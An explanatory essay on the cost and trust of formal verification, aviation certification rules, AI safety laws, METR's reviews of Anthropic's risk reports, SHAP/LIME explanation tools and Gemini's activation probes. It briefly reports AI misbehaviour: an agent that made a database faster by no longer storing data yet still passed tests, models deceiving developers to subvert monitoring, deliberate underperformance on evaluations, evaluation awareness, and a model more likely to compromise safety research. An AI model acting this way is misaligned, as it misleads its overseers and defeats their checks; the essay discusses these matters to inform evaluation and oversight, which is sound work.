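While proving that the C code matched a detailed design, the team found 160 bugs, only 16 of which also came up in testing, early use or static analysis. The proof assumes that the compiler, the hardware and some low-level code work correctly, so it does not rule out errors in them.

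Every later change to the kernel could also require changes to the proof:

| Change | Work to prove the kernel correct again |
|---|---|
| Small local optimisation | Little, roughly in proportion to the change |
| Independent new system call | Less than a person-week |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | 1.5 to 2 person-years |
| New way of replying to messages | About 1 person-year |

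The last change affected less than 5% of the code, but it broke assumptions used throughout the proof. Larger systems are also disproportionately harder to prove correct. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) cites a study of seL4 and other large proofs which suggests that a proof's length grows with the square of the length of the statement being proved, so doubling the statement's length roughly quadruples the proof's.

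### What practitioners name as barriers

Gleirscher and Marmsoler (2020) surveyed 216 people about formal methods and found that scalability, skills and education were among the main challenges. The *Survey on the Barriers to the Industrial Adoption of Formal Methods* questioned 31 people in US aerospace, where regulators certify software. The top barriers they reported were education, tools, and working conditions such as contracts, schedules and staff changes.

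*Toward Practical Deductive Verification* (Brugger, Denis and Müller, 2025) draws on 29 of 30 hour-long interviews with people who use proofs to verify programs. Nineteen participants said the work demands a lot of expertise, and 12 mentioned the difficulty of keeping proofs up to date. Ten brought up the balance of costs and benefits, and one of them called verification "ridiculously expensive". Twenty-two said the decision to verify software should depend on how critical it is.

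These people had different problems from the users of static analysis, who complained about unwanted or unclear warnings. Someone using a proof tool has to do much of the work before getting any result, and may not understand a failure. One participant said that a failed proof can mean either a bug in the program or a problem with the tool, and that it's hard to tell which. Ten participants wanted tools to produce a counterexample, like the sequence of steps a model checker reports.

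The interviews probably understate the barriers. Seventeen of the 30 participants developed tools they used, and 21 worked in academia or the public sector. Engineers who tried to prove something and gave up, as RacerD's developers did, would be unlikely to take part.

### Proofs written by AI

Most of these complaints date from before AI could write long proofs with little help. *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, by an engineer at the verification company Galois, describes an earlier stage, when Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, could complete many difficult steps but needed an expert to manage the project.

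By late 2026, AI agents had verified whole systems. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) reports a proof about xv6, a small operating-system kernel for teaching. The proof took 102 days and cost less than $3,000 in Claude subscriptions, plus the cost of renting computers. People still wrote 6,058 prompts, nearly 60 a day, though half had 13 words or fewer. *SafeJIT* (2026) describes a 29-day proof, down to the machine code, of an engine that translates programs into machine instructions as they run.

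Calendar days aren't comparable with seL4's person-years, as SafeJIT's developers warn. But if one person had worked on xv6 for all 102 days, the total would be about 0.3 person-years, or 1.4 for five people, compared with 20 for the seL4 proof. The two proofs don't cover the same things, so this gives only a rough idea of the effort saved. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) estimates that AI agents cut the cost of verified security software by a factor of 20 to 40.

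AI has also made it practical to verify many programs at once. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Lucas, Lynch et al., 2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Claude also found bugs that people had missed for years. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, so fuzzers had already been testing them. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) puts the length of the proofs at 180 million lines, or about 1.5 million per library. At Google DeepMind, AI agents wrote over three million lines to verify the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal, as Kohli and Chaudhuri report in *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (2026).

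These proofs are far longer than seL4's, but that doesn't make them stronger. The seL4 proof covers everything in the kernel's specification, whereas Claude proved selected properties of each library. SafeJIT's developers add that a proof's length matters much less to an agent than its difficulty, and that much of their own proof was "easy but long".

Anthropic's researchers used an AI model to put Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. The work took 11 days, where mathematicians had expected several years, and the model proved 29,500 intermediate theorems along the way (SiliconANGLE). In one respect the task was easier than verifying software, because mathematicians had agreed for centuries on what the theorem says.

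Curl's maintainers had to judge AI bug reports themselves, but a computer can check an AI-written proof step by step. People still have to decide whether it proves the right thing. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) similarly argues that AI has made proofs easier to produce without, by itself, making them easier to trust.

AI companies and researchers ran these projects, largely to find out what was possible. The results show that producing proofs now takes far fewer resources, but they don't yet establish that ordinary development teams will keep proofs up to date as their software changes.

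### Whether specifications are now the bottleneck

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that the bottleneck has moved to specifications, models and the choice of assumptions because proofs now take less work to produce. They write for Runtime Verification, which sells verification services, so they have a commercial interest in the claim.

Some properties are fairly easy to specify because they depend little on what a particular program is for. A rule such as "never read outside the allotted memory" applies to almost any program, and checking it would have been enough to expose Heartbleed.

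It's harder to specify what one program should do. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes lean-zip, a compression program with a proof that compressing any data and then decompressing it returns the original. A program that left all data unchanged would also have this property, but would save no space. Lorica also describes an AI agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data, and the changed database still passed the tests. A proof would have caught this only if the specification required the database to store data.

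*The Prover Is the Judge* reports that a proof tool couldn't detect some of the defects in AI-written software. The developers found them by testing the software against known answers, connecting it to other programs, and having people read the specifications. The seL4 team also had to correct its specifications and made about 300 changes to the most abstract one during the first stage of the proof. About half of the changes at that stage concerned bugs in the design or algorithms, and the rest made the proof easier.

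Even in mathematics, a computer-checked proof can need further checks. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) discusses OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of which came with code in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. It warns that AI-generated Lean code needs certain tests before anyone relies on it, and that in many cases nobody had yet run them systematically.

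The bottleneck hasn't moved entirely from proofs to specifications, because specifications were already a problem and proofs still take some work. In Brugger and colleagues' interviews, one participant called getting the user's intent into a precise form "the bottleneck", while 12 named the proof as one of the hardest parts. In July 2026, *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* still attributed the rarity of verified software to the need to write proofs by hand. The people who verified xv6 also had to guide their agents throughout. But AI has reduced the work of writing proofs far more clearly than the work of deciding what to prove.

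AI can help draft specifications, and even an imperfect one may be useful. Tolmach and Klaus describe how Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, asked a model to describe some of Anthropic's software formally. A couple of short prompts led to 16 proposed changes that fixed bugs. This worked well for finding faults but didn't prove that the software was correct. For that, someone has to check that the specification matches what the developers want, and one of Brugger and colleagues' participants considered specifications harder to understand than code.

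Microsoft reduced this work by sharing specifications. Its 210 rules applied to thousands of similar drivers, and the developers who ran SDV didn't have to write any rules themselves. A team whose program doesn't closely resemble others can reuse general rules about memory, but it has to specify the rest of the program's intended behaviour itself.

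## Tools required by certifiers, laws and outside reviewers

Microsoft can make driver developers run an analyser because it decides which drivers to certify for Windows. Regulators have similar power over a whole industry. Civil aviation regulators have used it for decades to set how companies must check their software, and several governments now have laws on how AI developers must manage risk.

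### What DO-178C demands

Aviation authorities judge the software on commercial aircraft by a standard called DO-178C. It divides software into five levels, from A, where a failure could bring down the aircraft, to E, where a failure would not affect safety. A developer has to meet 71 objectives for level A software but only 26 for level D.

Engineers write high-level requirements for what the program does and low-level requirements for what each part of the code computes. They test the program against both, using normal and abnormal inputs, and must show that their tests exercised the code thoroughly. At level A, tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. Suppose a program reverses an engine's thrust only if the aircraft is on the ground and the pilot has pulled a lever. Engineers need one test with both conditions true, one with only the first false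 and one with only the second false, but they don't need one with both false.

*Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy and Ledinot, 2013) reports that projects can spend up to seven times as much on verification as on other development work. It adds that since 1992, when the previous version of the standard came out, nobody had attributed a death to software that failed to implement its requirements. That record is impressive, but it doesn't show which checks mattered, and it leaves out faults in the requirements themselves. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, the flight control software correctly implemented dangerous requirements.

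### Proof in place of tests

DO-333, a supplement that came out with DO-178C in 2011, lets engineers use formal proof to meet some objectives that previously called for tests. It makes little sense to count the lines of code that a proof has run, so DO-333 replaces that measurement with four other checks:

1. Every requirement has a proof, and engineers have justified every assumption behind it.
2. The requirements cover every input condition and every output.
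3. The code has no unintended links between its inputs and outputs.
4. The code contains nothing that no requirement calls for. Engineers must establish this by review or some other analysis that isn't formal.

Engineers still have to test the software on the real hardware.

If a proof tool wrongly reports success, there may be no later test to catch the fault. Another companion standard, DO-330, therefore sets out how a company must qualify a tool before relying on its results without checking them separately. Its rules are strictest for tools that produce code for the aircraft, because they can add faults. A verification tool can only miss faults, so the rules for it are lighter, though they get somewhat stricter if engineers use its results to skip other checks on critical software.

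To qualify its first proof tool, Caveat, under the older rules, Airbus had to show that the tool gave the expected results on a representative set of cases. Some vendors now help with this work. AbsInt's *Relation to safety standards* says that its analysers come with a manual describing the qualification data that DO-178C requires. A research tool without a company to provide such help is at a disadvantage, no matter how good its analysis is.

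### What Airbus and Dassault gained

In 2002, Airbus began replacing some unit tests, which check one function at a time, with proofs. An engineer writes the low-level requirements as logical formulas, and a tool called Caveat tries to prove that each C function meets its requirements. Airbus calls this method unit proof and used it for parts of the critical software on the A380, A400M and A350.

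DO-178B mentioned formal methods only as an "alternative method", so Airbus had to negotiate with the certification authorities. Persuading them was apparently "not a trivial matter", according to the slides *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (2011). Airbus also had to examine the compiler's output, because Caveat proves properties of the source code, but the aircraft runs the compiled program. And engineers had to look for unreachable code by hand.

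Moy and Ledinot report that unit proof still took less effort overall than unit testing, mainly because engineers can rerun the proofs automatically after a change, which makes maintenance easier. The size of the benefit is uncertain because Moy and Ledinot give no figure for it and their co-author Hervé Delseny worked at Airbus. But Airbus kept using the method on later aircraft, which suggests that it didn't take more effort than testing.

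Dassault-Aviation, where Ledinot worked, used proof experimentally on the flight control software of its Falcon business jets. Engineers had been spending about a person-month on each release checking by hand that abnormal inputs couldn't break certain assumptions in the software. A specialist needed about a person-month to set up an automatic analysis, which other engineers could then mostly rerun and update themselves. Dassault gained nothing on the first release but saved roughly a person-month on each later one, so a company that expected to release the software only once would have had no economic reason to set up the analysis.

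The authorities required Airbus to show that its code met its requirements, but they didn't require proof. Testing was an expensive way to show this, and Airbus got permission to use proof instead. That permission seems to have mattered a great deal. In *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products* (2009), Souyris, Wiels and colleagues wrote that Airbus had so far introduced only formal techniques that earned "certification credit", meaning that their results counted towards approval. They noted that engineers could also use such techniques just for debugging, as Amazon's engineers would soon do with TLA+.

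A written route to approval doesn't guarantee wide use. NASA's *DO-333 Case Studies* explains that people expected companies to need more guidance before formal methods became part of certification. In 2012, NASA commissioned Boeing and Rockwell Collins to write worked examples for applicants and authorities.

### Coding rules in cars

Car makers' experience with MISRA C, a set of rules for writing safer C programs, has been less encouraging. ISO 26262, the main standard for the safety of electronics in road vehicles, recommends restricting programmers to a safer subset of C and gives MISRA C as an example. Car makers often require compliance in their suppliers' contracts. A static analyser can check most of the rules, so a supplier can easily produce a compliance report.

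It is much harder to show that compliance prevents faults. In *Assessing the Value of Coding Standards* (2008), Cathal Boogerd and Leon Moonen compared violations of MISRA C with known faults in one industrial project. Violations of some rules identified faulty code better than chance, but for many other rules, no violation was linked to a known fault. Because any edit can introduce a fault, they warned that following the whole standard might have made the software less reliable.

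The project developed software for receiving television on mobile devices, and results could differ for software that controls a car's brakes. But when a tool flags harmless code, a supplier with a contract to meet has no equivalent of Google's "Not useful" button, and will either edit the code or write a justification for leaving it alone.

### What the AI laws require

AI laws don't yet contain anything as detailed as DO-178C. These are the main requirements for the largest developers:

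| Rule | Applies from | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a report with each new frontier model; report critical safety incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Annual independent audits, starting in 2028 |
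| EU general-purpose AI code of practice | Signed voluntarily since 2025 | Evaluate models for systemic risks, use outside evaluators in many cases, and report to the EU's AI Office |

SB 53 requires a framework to describe how the developer sets risk thresholds, decides whether its safeguards are adequate, uses outside assessors and manages risks from its own internal use of a model. The developer chooses the methods. New York's law is similar, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois law as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers.

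Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires evidence from a model's internals or gives a developer any credit for producing it. SB 53 does require a developer to report some deception as a critical safety incident. The model must have deceived the developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Interpretability might help a developer discover such a case, but a developer that never looks has less to report, much as Coverity's customers could keep their error counts down by refusing to upgrade.

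The Illinois audits could create more demand, depending on what auditors ask to see. An auditor who only compares a developer's conduct with its published framework will ask about interpretability only if the framework mentions it.

The EU code gives developers a somewhat better reason to use interpretability. Signatories promise state-of-the-art evaluations and must try to minimise the risk that a model deceives its evaluators, for example by deliberately performing badly. The code's examples of evaluation methods include question sets, red-teaming (attempts to provoke harmful behaviour) and simulations. Interpretability isn't among them, but the list is open, so a developer could use it. Signatories also promise some outside evaluators access to a model's written chain of thought, which is text the model produces, not a record of its activations.

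Laws that hold a company to its own framework can also encourage it to promise less. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a dispute about this between the policy advocate Nathan Calvin and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Calvin complained that Anthropic was the first company to add a weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its main safety policy, and that this framework had no binding provisions on internal deployment. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility, and pointed out that Anthropic had argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than California passed.

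Both could be right. A developer may need freedom to change its methods, and a separate legal document is a convenient way to keep that freedom. Unfortunately, this also gives developers a reason to leave interpretability work out of the legal document. If a company audits every model's activations before release and writes this into its legal framework, a rushed release without the audit could become a violation. It can do the same audits without that legal risk by leaving them out of the framework.

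### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Outside reviewers can ask for evidence that no law mentions. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on the risks from its models. In October 2025, METR agreed that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low, but warned that Anthropic's evaluations could have missed misaligned reasoning.

As part of a longer argument about misalignment, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) claims that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Anthropic bases this on its experience with earlier models, its experiments with training processes designed to produce misalignment, the particular training its models received, and its alignment assessment of the models. Findings from a model's internals fit most naturally into that assessment. The report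 also lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes, which interpretability might help with.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's response in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk being low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

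White-box evidence therefore seems to have had little effect on the verdict. If a model can't do much harm, a reviewer can accept that the risk is low without knowing what the model represents internally. That argument will get weaker as models become more capable, and developers will need better evidence that their models are not misaligned. METR's criticism could then create demand for interpretability, but only if reviewers find interpretability results convincing.

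The review was also "relatively lightweight". Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. A reviewer with only a report can find gaps in its argument but can't rerun an experiment on the model. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication of the review or removed any part of it, though it did neither.

Anthropic has since offered more access. The company's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". Anthropic had also signed a White House accord in which AI developers pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. No law forced it to give METR this much access, so Anthropic could presumably withdraw it.

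METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show both the value and the limits of access to non-public data. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion, which rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR saw extensive non-public data for the August report. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

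The public can't judge much of the evidence for itself. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe the kinds of evidence removed, so readers at least know how much they have to take on trust.

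### How much outsiders can check

Developers also publish system cards, technical reports on how they built and tested a model. Simula, a Norwegian research institute, studied whether outsiders can verify their contents. Its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares that card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Leon Moonen, who had studied MISRA C with Boogerd, contributed to the analysis.

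They found that outsiders couldn't reproduce several of Anthropic's best benchmark results. Some depended on internal testing software, private evaluation methods, large amounts of computing power or model settings that customers can't use. OpenAI and Google had similar limitations, and Anthropic disclosed more than either about how its models compared with competitors'.

The card did include unwelcome results, such as the UK AI Security Institute's finding that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older models to compromise safety research tasks. Simula's researchers objected that Anthropic put such results beneath a reassuring headline. A law that requires publication would not fix this, because Anthropic had already published the results.

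Interpretability results are even harder to check than benchmark results. An outsider can give a public model questions similar to a benchmark's, but can't repeat a study of activations that the developer keeps private.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR argues that talk of verification is premature, because companies' safety claims are too vague for anyone to prove or disprove and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Cotra instead wants companies and outside investigators to produce much more evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Competitors could then try each other's methods, scientists outside the companies could help set standards, and readers could tell a careful evaluator from one that was too friendly.

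For interpretability, it seems right to establish what a tool misses before auditors check that companies use it. An auditor can confirm that a company ran an NLA on 500 transcripts, but that is useful only if somebody has already established what the NLA would probably have missed.

### Whether to require interpretability

Supporters of a requirement can point to Microsoft, which made SDV compulsory for its own drivers and fixed every bug it found in them, and to Airbus, which introduced formal proof where it earned certification credit. An AI developer under pressure to release a model has a reason to skip a slow audit if its competitors can skip theirs, and a rule for everyone would remove the advantage of skipping it.

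The case against such a rule is that it could commit everyone to a method that doesn't work well. SDV was already accurate when Microsoft made it compulsory, but nobody has yet shown that NLAs are. Methods also change quickly. A regulator who wrote a rule in 2024 might have chosen sparse autoencoders, and Anthropic introduced NLAs only two years later. Aviation's standard treated testing as the normal method from 1992 to 2011, even though Airbus had been using proof for about half that time. Airbus could do this because the old standard allowed alternative methods, which a badly written AI law might not.

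A sensible compromise would be to require developers to answer a specific question but let them choose the method. For example, a regulator could require a developer to show that a model's good behaviour in safety tests doesn't depend on the model recognising that it is being tested. The developer could use interpretability, better disguised tests or both. MISRA C does nearly the opposite, since it prescribes how programmers write code but leaves open whether this prevents faults.

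Regulators would also need something like DO-330's qualification, so that developers couldn't satisfy the rule with an impressive but unreliable tool. Researchers could train models with known hidden flaws, mix them with ordinary models, and measure how many flaws a tool finds and how often it raises a false alarm. Airbus qualified Caveat in a broadly similar way, using cases with known answers. Choosing representative cases is difficult. Avionics engineers know a good deal about the mistakes people make in C, but a flaw planted in a model may be easier to find than one that arises by accident in training.

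## Feature-attribution tools among machine-learning practitioners

Feature-attribution tools are interpretability tools that estimate how much each input contributed to a model's prediction. They have already spread through industry, mostly without laws requiring them, and data scientists often use them when building models for purposes such as lending and healthcare. The two best-known methods are SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) and LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), and both are available as free software.

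SHAP and LIME vary a model's inputs and measure how its predictions change, so they don't need its activations. This makes them easier to set up than probes or sparse autoencoders, but they describe the model's behaviour rather than its internal steps.

### Two explanations of one loan decision

Suppose a bank's model predicts the risk that an applicant won't repay a loan, using only two facts:

| Large debts | Past bankruptcy | Predicted risk |
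|---|---|---|
| No | No | 20% |
| Yes | No | 60% |
| No | Yes | 40% |
| Yes | Yes | 55% |

In this invented model, a past bankruptcy slightly lowers the risk for someone with large debts, perhaps because people who have recently gone bankrupt can't easily do so again. An applicant with both gets a risk of 55%, and the bank wants to know why.

SHAP starts from a baseline, here an applicant with neither the bankruptcy nor the debts, and adds the facts in every possible order. Adding the bankruptcy first raises the predicted risk by 20 points, from 20% to 40%. Adding it after the debts lowers the risk by 5 points, from 60% to 55%. SHAP's score for the bankruptcy is the average, +7.5. The debts add 40 points if they come first and 15 if they come second, so their score is +27.5. The two scores add up to 35 points, the difference between the baseline and the prediction. The averaging rule comes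 from game theory, where it divides a payoff fairly among players.

LIME makes many altered copies of the applicant's record, gets the model's prediction for each, and fits a simple formula to the results, giving the most weight to the copies most like the original. If nearly all the weight goes to the original and to copies with one fact changed, the formula assigns +15 to the debts and −5 to the bankruptcy.

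The bankruptcy raised the predicted risk according to SHAP and lowered it according to LIME. Neither result is a mistake, because SHAP compares the applicant with someone who has neither debts nor a bankruptcy, while LIME describes how the prediction changes when this applicant's data changes slightly. A loan officer who saw only one of the two charts probably wouldn't realise that the other method gave the opposite result.

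An exact SHAP calculation can require every combination of inputs, which is four combinations for two inputs, 128 for seven and over a million for 20. The software has shortcuts for some kinds of model, and for others it usually works from a sample of the combinations.

### What data scientists saw in the charts

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues tested whether feature-attribution tools help data scientists notice problems with a model. They interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about common problems in their work. Then they planted similar problems in census data from 1994 and trained models on it to predict who earned more than $50,000. For example, they changed the recorded age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average for the whole dataset, as an analyst might when filling in missing ages. The models learned that 38-year-olds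 were unusually likely to have high incomes.

Eleven data scientists explored the data and a model, using a tool and a printed tutorial. Five used SHAP, and six used a tool for generalised additive models (GAMs), which add up a separate score for each input, so that people can plot each score directly. On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems. This average overstates how well the tools worked, because two of the problems were not faults in the data. Ten participants noticed that a model trained on 1994 data might not work today, and eight recognised that 20 wrong predictions were too few to show how to improve the model. Participants caught the four faults in the data only 11 times out of a possible 44.

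They were still confident that they understood the charts, rating themselves 5.6 out of 7 on average. One participant saw the jump at age 38 and accepted it: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another didn't fully understand SHAP's scores but trusted them because the tool was popular. A third couldn't understand how SHAP calculated its scores, became sceptical and stopped relying on it.

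Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. About half saw charts with the input names rearranged, so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important. Compared with those who saw the real charts, they were less confident that the model was reasonable, but about as willing to deploy it and no more likely to voice suspicions. Across all groups, about two-thirds leaned toward rating the model ready to deploy. Only 5.6% could accurately explain the scores in a chart of a single prediction, and 54.6% didn't understand them at all.

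People with more machine-learning experience gave lower deployment ratings, as did those who read the charts more accurately. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026), a more recent study of 23 data scientists, also found that experts used these tools more cautiously than novices. In the 2020 survey, GAM users read their charts more accurately than SHAP users. Making the charts interactive may not be enough to encourage more careful thinking, since it didn't help when Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) tested it in *Interpretability Gone Bad*.

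The 2020 study had no group that worked without a tool, so it can't show that people would have made better decisions without one. Participants were also judging an unfamiliar model that nobody was going to deploy, and might have taken more care with a model of their own.

Many of these data scientists accepted charts that they didn't understand, unlike Coverity's customers, who often rejected correct warnings that they didn't understand. This may be because accepting a warning means more work, while accepting a reassuring chart lets a project go ahead. If so, a low complaint rate is much weaker evidence in favour of an explanation tool than of a static analyser.

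### When explanations disagree

A data scientist who doubts one explanation can try another method, but may get a different answer. Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and financial companies who used methods such as SHAP and LIME for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Twenty-two almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 often found that the explanations disagreed.

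All but one of the 25 practitioners said that scores from different methods weren't directly comparable. They looked instead at which inputs ranked highest, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the prediction. One data scientist described two explanations of a refused loan, one in which a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal and another in which it counted against it. They said the prediction could be trusted with the first explanation but not the second. In the invented loan example, though, both explanations are accurate, so picking the more sensible one wouldn't show whether the model is sound.

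To measure disagreement, Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four datasets. Their simplest measure takes the k most important inputs according to each method:

feature agreement = number of inputs on both lists / k

If two top-five lists have three inputs in common, their agreement is 60%. One dataset, about criminal defendants, had only seven inputs, so any two top-five lists share at least three and their agreement is at least 60%. Stricter measures are more informative. Across full rankings of the seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative correlation on multiple defendants, meaning that inputs one method ranked high tended to rank low with the other. Disagreement was generally stronger for a dataset of German loan applicants, which had 20 inputs. For news articles, where each word is an input, most pairs of methods put fewer than 10% of the top 11 words in the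 same position.

When LIME and KernelSHAP, a general-purpose version of SHAP, scored the same large regions of an image, their feature agreement was 95%. But two other methods that scored individual pixels produced rankings with almost no correlation.

The researchers also showed 25 people, about half from industry, pairs of explanations for the same prediction and asked which they would rely on if the two disagreed. Participants chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time and Gradient × Input 7%. A third of their reasons were about the method in general, such as its theory or how recently it had come out. Another 32% were that one explanation fitted their intuition better, and 23% were that LIME and SHAP suited tabular data.

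Relying on intuition is risky here. If a model has learned to use something it shouldn't, an accurate explanation will look wrong, and a data scientist who chooses the more plausible one will miss the fault. People outside data science may also rely on intuition. *Transparent AI* (Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which experts in a field based their trust on how well an explanation matched what they already knew.

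Fourteen of the 25 participants had encountered disagreements between explanations in their own work. Seven resolved them with a personal rule, such as using a favourite algorithm, and five had no clear way to resolve them. Only two suggested measuring how faithfully each explanation reflected the model. Krishna and colleagues report that 86% used arbitrary rules or didn't know what to do, which is 12 of those 14 people.

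### The toolkits in 2026

These studies describe how people used the tools several years ago. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of industry practitioners published between 2019 and August 2025. Before 2022, practitioners had limited familiarity with fairness and interpretability toolkits. Studies since 2023 describe practitioners using them in daily work, for example to audit products. Practitioners have also begun to customise SHAP and LIME explanations to highlight what matters to a particular audience. *How do ML practitioners perceive explainability?* (2025), one of the reviewed studies, interviewed 14 practitioners from 11 companies and found that they often used both methods.

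The evidence for this change comes mostly from what practitioners told researchers. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments. Still, the growth in use is probably real, because so many studies report it.

Understanding seems to have improved much less. Deng and colleagues found over 120 papers in which even people assigned to responsible-AI work often lacked expertise or training. Misreadings like those from 2020 kept appearing in studies from 2023 to 2025, and technical staff often hadn't learned how to present SHAP or LIME results to managers, designers or compliance staff. More than 120 papers reported a lack of support from employers, and more than 100 reported that tools and guidelines were too general for the product or stage of work. Hanna Wallach and Jennifer Wortman Vaughan co-wrote the review and also worked on the 2020 study, so the two papers'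 agreement isn't entirely independent.

The review contains little about the developers of the most advanced AI models. Most of the studies concern older kinds of machine learning, and Deng and colleagues call for research inside companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), Dhaini, Müller and colleagues say that SHAP and LIME aren't directly applicable to large language models because they need too much computing power and memory. A prompt may contain thousands of words, and each altered version of it requires another run of a very large model. In their interviews, the researchers also found low satisfaction with current explanation methods for language applications.

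### What widespread use leaves open

Ease of use helps explain why these tools spread. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods, mostly feature attribution. When asked why they chose a method, with multiple answers allowed, 18 cited easy implementation or good documentation, 16 popularity, and only 10 rigorous research. Only three said complying with regulations was one of their goals.

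Fifteen of the 34 didn't know how to check the quality of an explanation, and eight hadn't evaluated whether it was faithful to the model or had assumed it was. A tool that is easy to install and produces a readable chart can attract users whether or not the chart is accurate. A developer can reproduce a fuzzer's crash by rerunning the saved input, but nothing visibly fails when an explanation is wrong. The number of users is therefore weak evidence of accuracy.

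Even an accurate explanation may not improve decisions. A good test would randomly assign data scientists to receive real explanations, scrambled ones or none for a mix of sound and faulty models, then count how many faulty models each group rejected. The 2020 survey compared real charts with scrambled ones, and there was no detectable difference between the two groups' willingness to deploy a flawed model.

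### Imperfect explanations as leads

Defenders of these tools can reply that even an imperfect explanation helps with debugging if it suggests where to look. Four of the 11 participants in the 2020 study questioned the pattern in the age data, and one survey respondent asked, "what the heck is happening with the 37/38 year olds?" Anyone who asks this can check the original records and see that suspiciously many high earners are exactly 38. If the chart is misleading, the data scientist has lost only a little time. Anthropic's researchers similarly treat NLA descriptions, which can be false, as leads to check by other methods.

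Some broader evidence supports this reply. *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020) cites an earlier study in which people became better at debugging a model when their understanding matched its behaviour. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 18 of the 34 respondents had used explanations for debugging, among other goals, and 26 said that explanations had helped moderately or significantly. But Moshkovitz and colleagues warn that satisfied users may have been more likely to respond, and that people can be enthusiastic about explanations they misunderstand. The argument for debugging is convincing mainly because developers can check the leads they get from explanations, and much less because users say they are satisfied.

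It is weaker when the person who receives the explanation can't check it. *The explanation dialogues* (2025) asked experts what explanations should provide under the EU's data protection law. The experts found SHAP charts confusing, and two thought the charts might mislead people, but one said that customers could contest a decision "even if they do not understand the explanation". Contesting a decision helps only if the chart directs customers to the right fact. In the loan example, SHAP's chart would show the bankruptcy counting against the applicant. If the applicant persuaded the bank that it was a clerical error, the predicted risk would rise from 55% to 60%.

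## Activation probes in Google's Gemini

Google uses probes in Gemini, its family of AI models, to detect people seeking help with cyberattacks. This is the clearest case so far of a mass-market product using an interpretability method. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, by János Kramár, Joshua Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes the research behind it. A probe in operation produces only a score, which software can act on without anyone interpreting it, and anyone with labelled examples can count the probe's mistakes. A SHAP chart, by contrast, is useful only if somebody interprets it correctly, and Kaur and colleagues found that data scientists often didn't.

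### How to train a probe

Engineers start by collecting conversations and labelling each one harmful or harmless. They run the conversations through the model and store its activations, which are the lists of numbers that each successive layer of the model computes for every token. Kramár and colleagues stored the activations from a layer halfway through the model.

The engineers then train a small classifier on the stored activations. The usual starting point, according to Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, is logistic regression on a single layer:

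score = σ(w · x + b)

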